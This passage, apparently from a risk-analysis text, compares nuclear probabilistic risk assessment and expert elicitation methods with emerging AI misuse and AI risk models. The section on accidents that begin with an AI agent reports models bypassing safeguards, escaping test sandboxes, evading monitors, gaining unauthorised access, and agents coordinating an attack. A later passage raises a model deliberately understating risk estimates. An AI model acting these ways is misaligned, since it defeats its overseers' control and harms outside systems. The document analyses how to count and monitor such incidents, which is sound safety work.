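No American commercial reactor has had a large break in its main cooling pipes. Idaho National Laboratory took its rates for such breaks from a draft of *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), for which Tregoning, Abramson and Scott asked experts to combine service records, calculations of how pipes fracture and their knowledge of the plants. For pressurized water reactors, the 90% interval for the rate runs from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a factor of nearly 3,000. The mean is about 75 times lower than the rate WASH-1400 used for breaks of similar size.

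The NRC wanted these estimates because it was reconsidering how large a break designers must plan for, so the difference could affect the rules. The operating record is too short to resolve the difference, since about 3,100 reactor critical years without a large break show only that the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

For earthquakes, analysts use a physical model. Geologists estimate how often the ground at a site will shake with a given strength, and engineers estimate how likely the plant is to fail at each strength. With illustrative figures, where g is the acceleration of gravity:

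| Peak shaking | Frequency per year | Chance of core damage | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 g | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.4 to 0.8 g | 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Over 0.8 g | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The strongest earthquakes contribute as much risk as those ten times more common, and their frequency is the hardest to estimate. WASH-1400 concluded that earthquakes added little risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. They objected to treating a large earthquake as a single point on the nearest fault, because these earthquakes release energy along long sections of a fault. They also cited calculations by Hsieh and Okrent, who allowed for mistakes in design and construction and found that earthquakes might add considerable risk. Lewis's panel still thought analysts could improve the estimate.

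### Sabotage and the design-basis threat

The panel called WASH-1400's omission of sabotage "deliberate, and proper", because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence, but it did not conclude that sabotage was unimportant. It noted that thick walls, earthquake supports and emergency cooling also make a plant harder to attack. It added that a saboteur could force a shutdown and expensive repairs much more easily than a meltdown.

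Lewis and colleagues also thought that designers should build and site plants differently where conventional war was possible, and that studies like WASH-1400 could help. War later raised the frequency of one initiating event at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which lost all outside power eight times in the first two years of Russian occupation, more than a hundred times the American rate.

For sabotage in peacetime, the NRC requires plant owners to defend against a defined attacker, called the design-basis threat. The public description includes cyberattacks, vehicle bombs, help from an insider, and well-trained, armed people who are willing to die. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. The description contains no estimate of how often such a group will attack. The NRC stages mock attacks at each plant, normally every three years. These provide some evidence about how likely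 a real attack would be to succeed, although the guards know roughly when to expect them.

The NRC limits the threat that plants must defend against to what it thinks a private guard force can reasonably handle, and in 2007 it decided not to include a deliberate airliner crash. A plant can therefore pass every exercise and remain exposed to a stronger attacker, and the exercises don't measure how likely such an attack is.

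### Splitting up the frequency of AI misuse

An analyst who does want a frequency for AI misuse can split it into factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar division in FAIR, a framework for cyber risk that separates the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. They add that some models of this kind treat the factors as independent or only weakly related, and that this can cause large errors.

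Suppose that 990 amateurs each make one attempt a year and succeed once in 10,000 tries, while ten professionals each make 100 attempts a year and succeed once in 20. Together they succeed about 50 times a year, almost entirely because of the professionals. The average person makes about two attempts a year, with a success probability of 0.0006 per attempt. Multiplying those averages by 1,000 people gives only 1.2 successes a year. This estimate is too low because the people who try most often are also the most skilled, so the analyst has to split attackers into types here too.

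### What is counted, and by whom

Most counts of cybercrime and fraud come from victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. These figures leave out failed attempts, victims who never noticed and victims who did not complain. Surveys can correct for some of these omissions. According to the national crime survey for England and Wales, victims report fewer than one in seven frauds to the authorities.

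Biological attacks are much rarer, and failed ones are easy to miss. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) found 33 from 1970 to 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which is based largely on news reports. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain, and the authorities learned what had happened only years later. If nobody had caught the cult for other crimes, the attempt might never have been recorded.

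AI companies can see attempts that never reach a victim, and publish some in threat reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries were using its Gemini model.

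These figures can't be added together because they count different things, including victims, targets, networks and countries. The companies also choose cases they think others can learn from, so the reports are better evidence of what attackers do than of how often they do it. The reports can help an analyst draw the event tree.

### Banned accounts

Companies also count the accounts they ban for misuse, but one actor can use many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, an average of 8,000 each. Google described a similar campaign against Gemini that month, but it counted prompts, of which there were more than 100,000.

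Even with one account per person, the number of bans depends on how good the company is at catching people:

bans = attempts × share detected + mistaken bans

The number of users an AI company bans for misuse does not show what share of misusers it caught, or how many people moved to a model that anyone can download and run privately. If bans rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, attempts may have doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 while the company kept catching half of them. Attempts may also have stayed at 4,000 while the share caught rose from a quarter to a half.

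A company could estimate the missing number by running two detection systems separately. Suppose one finds 200 misusers, the other finds 150, and 60 people are on both lists. The second system has found 60 of the first system's 200, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all misusers, there are 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500 in total. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. The method assumes that the systems miss people independently, and two AI monitors probably do not. If they miss the same people, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

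### When an attack becomes easier

Even a complete record of past attempts could understate future ones. Suppose that 1,000 people would like to carry out some attack but only 1% have the skill to try. Past records can contain attempts by at most ten of them, because the other 990 made no attempts, not even failed ones. If an AI system raises that share to 10%, the number who could try rises to 100 without anyone becoming more malicious.

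AI can also raise the number of attempts per person, as the extortion of 17 organisations suggests. The chance of success won't necessarily rise, because newcomers may be less able than those who managed without help, and defenders have AI too. An analyst therefore has to estimate each of these changes separately, rather than multiply an old rate by a single "AI factor". Attackers may also change their methods after the first attempt.

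### A bound for an attack that has never succeeded

The 33 biological attacks killed nine people in total. If success means killing at least 100 people, there were no successes in 50 years, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 0.06 successes a year. That upper bound is equivalent to one success every 17 years, so the lack of successes so far does not justify much confidence.

Splitting the frequency might seem to help:

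- attempts per year = 33/50 = 0.66
- upper bound on the chance of success = 3/33, or about 0.09
- upper bound on successes per year = 0.66 × 0.09 = 0.06

The split gives the same answer because the number of attempts cancels out, as the number of requests did in the bound for an AI model with a clean record. It gives a tighter bound only if one of the factors comes from other evidence, such as an experiment on how often novices complete a difficult laboratory step.

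Separating the frequency of attempts from their chance of success is more useful for working out what AI might change. If AI made attempts ten times as common and doubled their chance of success, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 1.2 successes a year. Using only the four years or so since capable chatbots became widely available would avoid mixing data from before and after that change, but the upper bound would be 3/4, or 0.75 successes a year, even if none of those years had a success.

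### Accidents that begin with an AI agent

An AI agent can start an accident without an attacker. In September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the models had bypassed safeguards, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitors. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

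An analyst could not use this alarming total as f, because it combines tests with real use and successful attempts with failed ones. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low rate can produce a large count. At a rate of 1.5%, for example, about 1.3 million runs would produce 20,000 incidents.

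That 1.5% is the share of test runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Mills notes that the model could not complete the task in these tests without escaping, so the figure is the probability of an attempt when the model has a strong reason to make one. Estimating how often attempts would occur in real work also requires an estimate of how often such a reason arises. If agents did 10 million tasks a year and one in 10,000 was impossible without escaping, 1,000 tasks would give them a reason to escape, and they would try in about 15. The one in 10,000 is a guess, and the estimated number of attempts is proportional to it.

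Some published figures have a denominator. nuclear-news' *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), a repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, gives second-hand figures for Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts and found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 35,000. The company then extended the search to 481 million transcripts. If it found no more cases, the rate over the larger set would be about one in 120 million. Both rates could be correct, because the larger set may contain far more work in which agents had no reason or opportunity to break into anything.

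The same article reports that Anthropic's monitors flagged 100,000 agent transcripts a week in August 2026, of which about 50 a week went to human reviewers. That is about 2,600 a year, but the figure counts suspected incidents. Changing the monitors' threshold could double it even if the agents behaved the same way, and it leaves out any incidents the monitors missed.

A usable count would need fixed criteria, like those engineers apply to reactor shutdowns. AI companies could agree to count an event only if an agent exceeded its permissions and a safeguard then had to stop it. They could keep separate counts for ordinary work and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and record the model version and the number of tasks.

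They would also have to decide what counts as one event. Hundreds of agents used a message board to coordinate their attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Because they coordinated, a single entry that records the attack's size would describe it better than hundreds of separate entries.

Even a good count might soon be out of date, because the agents and their controls keep changing. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, because the company was testing an unreleased model in an unusual way and has since improved its controls. Other executives and researchers doubt that companies can anticipate every way an agent might get round its limits.

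### Assuming an attack or estimating its frequency

Given these gaps, an AI developer might copy the design-basis threat. It would define an attacker by skill, money and time, assume that the attack happens, and test whether the safeguards hold. This assumption is safe for common attacks, because even if they average only five a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is over 99%. The developer still needs a rough estimate of the number of attacks, because a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attacks will fail about ten times a year if there are 10,000 attacks a year.

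Assuming that an attack occurs is also useful for testing whether a safeguard works against rare attacks, but much less useful for deciding which safeguard to buy. Suppose one safeguard would save 100 lives on average each time attack A occurs, and another would save 100 each time attack B occurs. If A occurs once in ten years and B once in a thousand, the first safeguard saves 100 times as many lives a year. A developer who assumes that both attacks occur would rank the two safeguards equally.

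The developer can often decide whether to buy a safeguard without knowing precisely how often attacks begin. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm on average per attack, it is worth buying if attacks come more often than once a century. Plausible estimates from once in five years to once in fifty differ by a factor of ten, but they all favour buying it. If the estimates run from once in ten years to once in a thousand, the decision depends on which is right, and assuming that an attack will happen hides the disagreement without resolving it.

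## Expert judgement where data are missing

When estimates of an attack's frequency differ by a factor of a hundred, expert opinion is often the only evidence left. Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for getting probabilities from experts, with rules for questioning them, scoring them and combining their answers. WASH-1400 had no such procedure. Rasmussen's team used judgement to set its failure ranges and to adjust the human error rates it borrowed, and nuclear analysts did not formalise that judgement until the next large study.

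### The NUREG-1150 panels

In the 1980s the NRC updated WASH-1400 with a study of five plants, usually cited by its document number, NUREG-1150. It took almost five years and cost $17 million. Reviewers criticised the informal use of expert opinion in the first draft, so the study team started the questioning again. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, set out the new procedure, which went roughly like this:

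1. The team chose experts with a range of views, and picked the issues that mattered most to the result and that data could not settle.
2. It wrote a precise statement of each issue.
3. Specialists trained the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities and to avoid common biases.
4. The experts heard technical presentations, then had several weeks to read, consult colleagues and run their own calculations.
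5. They discussed their analyses as a group.
6. Each expert gave probability distributions in a private interview and wrote down the reasons for them.
7. The team averaged the distributions with equal weights, and the experts reviewed the results.

A computer then sampled from the averaged distributions to find the uncertainty in the final risk.

*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) presented a peer review committee's findings to the NRC's commissioners. Herbert Kouts chaired the committee, and Rasmussen was a member. The committee preferred NUREG-1150's expert elicitation to the usual procedure, in which individual analysts made informal judgements and did not always document them. But it ranked elicitation below experiments and well-tested calculations, and it doubted that another set of experts would give the same answers. It thought the panels had too many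 analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. Many experts had to supply several thousand numbers each.

The committee also found cases where judgement had replaced work that somebody could have done. Experts estimated a 70 to 80% chance that cooling equipment would fail if its surroundings got hotter than its rated limit, but nobody had calculated how hot the equipment itself would get. In another case, experts estimated how a containment would fail if pressure rose over hours. The team later needed estimates for a rise within seconds, so its own staff extended the experts' estimates.

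In *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3* (Taylor, 1991), the staff replied that they had discussed nearly all such changes with the experts. They also argued that no PRA can do without judgement, because analysts apply a detailed calculation for one accident to a group of similar accidents, and somebody has to decide which accidents are similar enough.

The NRC's safety advisers had a basic objection to the expert panels on the later stages of a meltdown: "with insufficient information there can be no experts". They also worried that most panel members came from organisations that depended on the NRC for money. By the NRC staff's count, the study paid for about 30% of the experts, other NRC projects for 45% and the nuclear industry for 25%.

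### One expert in five

NUREG-1150 used two sets of earthquake estimates, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from EPRI, and Livermore's were consistently higher. The Kouts committee traced most of the gap to one of the five experts Livermore had asked to weigh eight models of how shaking weakens with distance. This expert gave all of his weight to a model he had devised, and the other four gave it none, so it got 20% of the total.

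A model with a fifth of the weight can dominate an average. If it implies 50 times as much hazard as the others, the average is 0.8 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 times the other four experts' estimate. The median hardly changes, and the medians of the two studies agreed reasonably well.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the studies had disagreed more because of their procedures than because of their science.

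The rules that followed, most recently set out in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), define four levels of study that require increasing effort. At Level 3, a small team collects the data and holds three workshops. The first is for reviewing the data, and at the second, scientists defend rival models. The team then builds its own weighted set of models and presents it for criticism at the third. A panel of peer reviewers follows the work throughout and must endorse the result.

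Scientists can still argue for a favourite model, but the team must judge every model on its merits. Under the guidelines, it should drop a model it finds indefensible instead of giving it a token weight. Because the team sets the weights, Livermore's fifth expert would have had to persuade it.

The team aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a team has done this, and adds that if such a test existed, nobody would need the study. A regulator therefore gets a documented argument that other specialists have checked, which is valuable, but no evidence that earlier studies of this kind turned out to be right.

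### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method in the late 1980s that does test the experts. His "classical model" adds seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the scoring. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares pᵢ, and let sᵢ be the shares of M seed questions whose true answers fell in each interval. The calibration score is

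calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the method also rewards precision:

information = the average over questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and analysts usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff.

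Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, with these illustrative results:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 46.5% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 53.1% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

C gives the narrowest intervals, but six of the ten don't contain the true value, when about one should miss it. If A, B and C put the chance that a safeguard fails at 20%, 5% and 60%, equal weights give a combined estimate of 28%, and these weights give 12%.

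The difference between A and B is less meaningful than it looks. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical answers except that one gets four medians exactly right. Because the method counts a true answer at the median as part of the interval below it, that expert's score falls from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05. But of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05, which is a good reason to test experts.

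Whatever the weights, analysts should average the experts' distributions, not their percentiles. Suppose one expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for an unknown percentage are 5, 15 and 25, and another's are 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the percentiles gives a 90% interval from 22.5 to 42.5. But if each expert's probability is spread evenly between percentiles and within each tail, each expert gives the true value only about a 13% chance of falling in that interval. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging percentiles also makes predictions worse, more so with equal weights than with performance weights.

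### Whether the weights beat a plain average

The NUREG-1150 staff defended equal weights by arguing that many studies had found them to perform best. Cooke's supporters disagree, and the dispute is hard to settle because analysts seldom learn the true answers to the questions they care about. Researchers therefore set aside some of the seed questions, whose answers are known, calculate the weights from the rest, and test how well the weighted combination predicts the answers to those set aside.

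Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 to compare weighting experts by their performance on test questions with weighting them equally. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies when tested on the same questions used to set them. When a fifth of the questions were set aside for testing, performance weights won in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

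Earlier tests had been less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the work to 40. Cooke replies that leaving out one question is unfair to his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. Whichever toss is left out, the combined forecast gives its actual result a 32% chance instead of 50%.

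This is a fair objection to Clemen's test, but it also shows that weights based on about ten answers are unstable. Colson and Cooke's own test leaves only two questions to predict in a study that has ten. Their performance-weighted combinations scored better overall because they were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, though their calibration on new questions was only about 75% as good. Equal weights may still be the better choice for a safety analyst, for whom an interval that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, unless some experts did very badly on the seed questions.

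### Delphi and IDEA

Other procedures rely on the experts to correct one another. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously in writing, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity stops a senior or forceful person from dominating, but experts may still move towards the middle of the group's answers without being persuaded by the reasons.

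The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps estimates private but allows open discussion. Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then compares the anonymous results and discusses why they differ, mainly to find misread questions and evidence that some members missed. The experts don't have to reach a consensus. Each makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these.

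| Method | Contact between experts | How their answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1150 | Group discussion, then private interviews | Equal weights |
| SSHAC, Level 3 | Workshops where scientists defend their models | A team weighs the models |
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Usually equal weights |
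| Classical model | Optional | Weights from seed questions |

An analyst can combine these methods, for example by adding seed questions to IDEA.

### Finding seed questions for AI

In the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), Xing and Morrow recognise a need for expert judgement when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is too complex to model accurately. AI accidents easily qualify, but it is less clear that anyone has the relevant expertise. Jackson and colleagues report that very few people know both a field such as virology and what AI systems can do in it, and that experts struggle to give informed estimates without some data to start from.

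Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the same field whose answers will arrive soon after the elicitation, and use questions about past events in a neighbouring field only as a last resort. They also want seed questions to take the same form as the real ones, because skill at one form may not carry over to another. In two studies, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

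AI offers plenty of seed questions of the preferred kind. An analyst could ask experts how a model due next month will score on a test, or how many attempts testers will need to defeat a new filter, and have the answers within weeks. These questions closely resemble those at some branches of an event tree, but they are much less like the question of how often someone will use AI to cause a catastrophe.

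In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions about world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, and hardly converged. When the institute later scored the short-range questions, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and neither was clearly more accurate overall. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions was also unrelated to their estimates of long-range risk. Weighting forecasters by their short-range accuracy would therefore have done little to settle the dispute about extinction.

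### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks

In 2025 the same institute published a study of how AI might change biological risk, for which it asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

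Most of the specialists did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. The panel was wrong by at least five years on the only part of the forecast that could be scored quickly. According to the specialists' own earlier answers, the condition for the higher risk had been at least partly met.

The 1.5% figure will be very hard to check. If it is right, the chance of five years without such an epidemic is 93%, and if 0.3% is right, the chance is 98.5%. Five years without one would therefore barely favour the lower figure. An epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, but by then it would be too late for the forecast to help prevent it.

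Forty-six people also provide less evidence than 46 independent measurements, because they read the same papers and go to the same meetings. If n equally accurate experts make errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that are typical of human forecasters, 46 specialists count as roughly eight to three. Briefings like those for NUREG-1150 make sure that everyone answers the same question, but they may also increase the correlation by giving everyone the same sources.

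The medians are more useful when compared with one another. The specialists thought that AI could multiply the risk by five and that two safeguards would undo most of the increase. Someone whose baseline is ten times too high may still be about right in estimating the safeguards' effect. But that estimate is also a judgement, and it depends on whether people can get round the safeguards by running a model privately.

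### Language models as simulated experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some developers of AI risk models have used language models in their place. Jackson and colleagues review the early tests. Capstick and colleagues used a language model to produce the starting distributions for statistical models, and tested the method on structured problems such as medical classification. Selby and colleagues found that language models could supply informative distributions, but that these differed between models and were biased towards well-documented situations. Quarks and colleagues obtained estimates of cyber risk that were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions when the conditions changed. These tests do not show that the estimates of AI risk were accurate. Matching human experts' estimates would not show this either, because the experts also disagree with one another.

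An analyst can ask a language model hundreds of seed questions, whereas a human expert might tire after 50. However, the model's training data may contain the answers, so only questions about unpublished results or events after the training data ends are a fair test. Such a test could still give good evidence of the model's calibration on short-range questions, and few human experts provide evidence of this kind.

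Asking many models, or one model in many roles, adds little. The error correlation found between leading models' forecasts is 0.77. By the formula, ten models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. Ten human forecasters would be equivalent to about three to five independent ones.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI systems is circular, because they may share the same blind spots. A capable model could also give misleadingly low estimates if doing so served its goals. Analysts can reasonably use language models to draft scenarios, find evidence that a panel has missed and check estimates for inconsistency, but they should not yet let a model supply the only estimate for an important branch.

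### What an average hides

Elicitation can still convey false confidence, as some of the experts who refused to give a number for WASH-740 had feared. Suppose half of a panel puts the yearly chance of an accident at one in 100 and the other half at one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 200, and the geometric average is one in 10,000. Nobody on the panel believes either figure, and the choice of average changes the result by a factor of 50. Once an analyst enters the chosen average in a tree beside a pump's failure rate, the two look like the same kind of number.

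The reason to ask experts for numbers anyway is that analysts who avoid numbers still make judgements, but other people cannot inspect those judgements. The Kouts committee could identify the one expert behind the high earthquake estimates only because Livermore had recorded each expert's weights separately.

The case for asking experts is stronger than the case against, as long as analysts publish each expert's answers and carry the full range through the calculation. Analysts can then see which disagreements change a decision and spend money on resolving those. Experiments can resolve some of them. If a panel disagrees about how much a model helps novices with one step of an attack, researchers can run a controlled trial of that step, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, and compare the result with the estimates. The measured result can then replace the estimates, and the question can serve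 as a seed question for the next panel. Disagreements about how many people will attempt such an attack are much harder to resolve by experiment, so analysts should show results for the high and low estimates separately.

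## AI risk models built on the nuclear pattern

Since 2025, researchers have published several AI risk models that break a catastrophe into steps and combine the estimates for each step, much as Rasmussen's team did. The value of their results depends mainly on the source of the inputs, and few of the inputs came from counting failures.

### Bands in place of failure rates

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, measure how often each fails and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. It adds that an AI system may develop new ways of failing, and compares such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

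The PRA for AI framework starts from a list of the system's "aspects" instead of its parts. These include what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. An assessor traces pathways forward from each aspect to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backward from each harm to whatever would make it possible, as in a fault tree. The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of each pathway in a wide band, such as an order of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

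If an assessor puts a pathway's likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and its harm between $1 billion and $10 billion, the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million a year. Many of WASH-1400's inputs were about as coarse, but a good number of them were based on counts of failures. An assessor using PRA for AI may have plenty of test results but still has to judge how often the behaviour seen in tests will harm people outside testing.

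### One ransomware scenario, number by number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more numerical approach with six steps: choose the scenarios, model each one, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate how AI would change each input, and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

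In their most detailed scenario, gangs of about ten people break into firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, steal and encrypt the firms' files, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the inputs are:

| Input | Best estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | An assumed total, reduced by rough shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | A compromise between 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Judgement about nine steps |
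| Loss per success | $0.8 million | Victim surveys and security firms' reports |

Multiplying them gives losses of $102 million a year.

The estimate of the number of gangs starts from one fairly solid figure. LockBit, a large ransomware group, once had 193 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with its software. The modellers assumed that three groups have 150 affiliates each and five have 50 each, for a total of 700, and that 200 of these affiliates are skilled ten-person gangs. They also assumed that 40% of the gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

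The steps of the attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The gang has to get in (60%), run its code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), explore the network (85%), spread through it (65%), collect files (90%), keep control from outside (90%), send the files out (85%) and encrypt what is left (80%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. The modellers consulted surveys of firms' defences, but they had no count of attempts and failures at each step. The chance of success would be 0.1% with all nine figures at the bottom of their ranges and 43% with all nine at the top.

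Analysts can partly check the scenario against other evidence. Criminal cases and gangs' own claims suggested three or four successful attacks per person per year, or about 35 per gang, but the model implies only 13. Using 35 would raise the annual loss to about $280 million. But when the modellers scaled their figures up to an assumed 3,000 ransomware criminals worldwide, they got ransoms of about $600 million a year. The reported total for 2024 was $813 million, and 35 successes per gang would imply about $1.7 billion. The model's 13 therefore looks more plausible than 35, though this depends on the assumed number of criminals. Analysts can make this comparison only because ransomware gangs succeed so often, and they have no such total for an attack that nobody has carried out.

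### Adding AI to the estimate

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used the benchmarks Cybench (40 hacking-competition problems) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. For each input, the specialists estimated what its value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given problem and all the easier ones.

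Linking a measured benchmark score to real attacks requires judgement, and the link is sometimes strained. For example, Murray and colleagues use Cybench's cryptography problems as a proxy for AI's effect on ransom negotiations, although they acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The model represents each probability estimate as a beta distribution, a curve that stays between 0 and 1, and uses a related curve for quantities such as the number of gangs. In each run, the computer draws every input from one expert's curves. This is better than mixing experts within a run, because an expert who overrates attackers at one step may overrate them at the next.

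The human panel covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers. They also gave the simulated experts the small-firm scenario, with the same diagram and baseline the human panel used. The human panel expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

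With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90% interval for the small-firm scenario runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. They raised the most likely value for seven of the nine steps. Multiplying the most likely values of all nine steps gives an 11% chance of success, compared with 6.4% from the same calculation without AI. The experts' most likely value for the overall chance of success is much lower, at 1.6%, because the product of nine uncertain numbers has a long tail of high values. The 1.6% is therefore not comparable with the 6.4%.

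In two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by the most capable states, the expected loss fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Such ranges leave out high values and so lower the mean, which means part of the fall comes from their shape. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the comparisons are more useful, although the change in the ranges affects the comparisons too.

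The models also leave out the developer's safeguards, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI system. WASH-1400, by contrast, was largely a study of safeguards. An analyst could add the chance of getting past the developer's safeguards as another factor. Until someone does, the models cannot show how much a better filter would reduce the risk.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

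*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using larger Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it.

The main advantage of a network is that it can represent a shared cause. Suppose attackers are equally likely to have good or poor AI, and each of nine steps succeeds 80% of the time with good AI and 20% with poor AI. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time overall, and multiplying the nine overall rates gives a 1 in 512 chance that every step succeeds. The correct answer is about 1 in 15, because attackers with good AI do well at every step. A network can produce this answer if the quality of the AI is a variable that points to all nine steps. Murray and colleagues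 use benchmark scores in a similar way.

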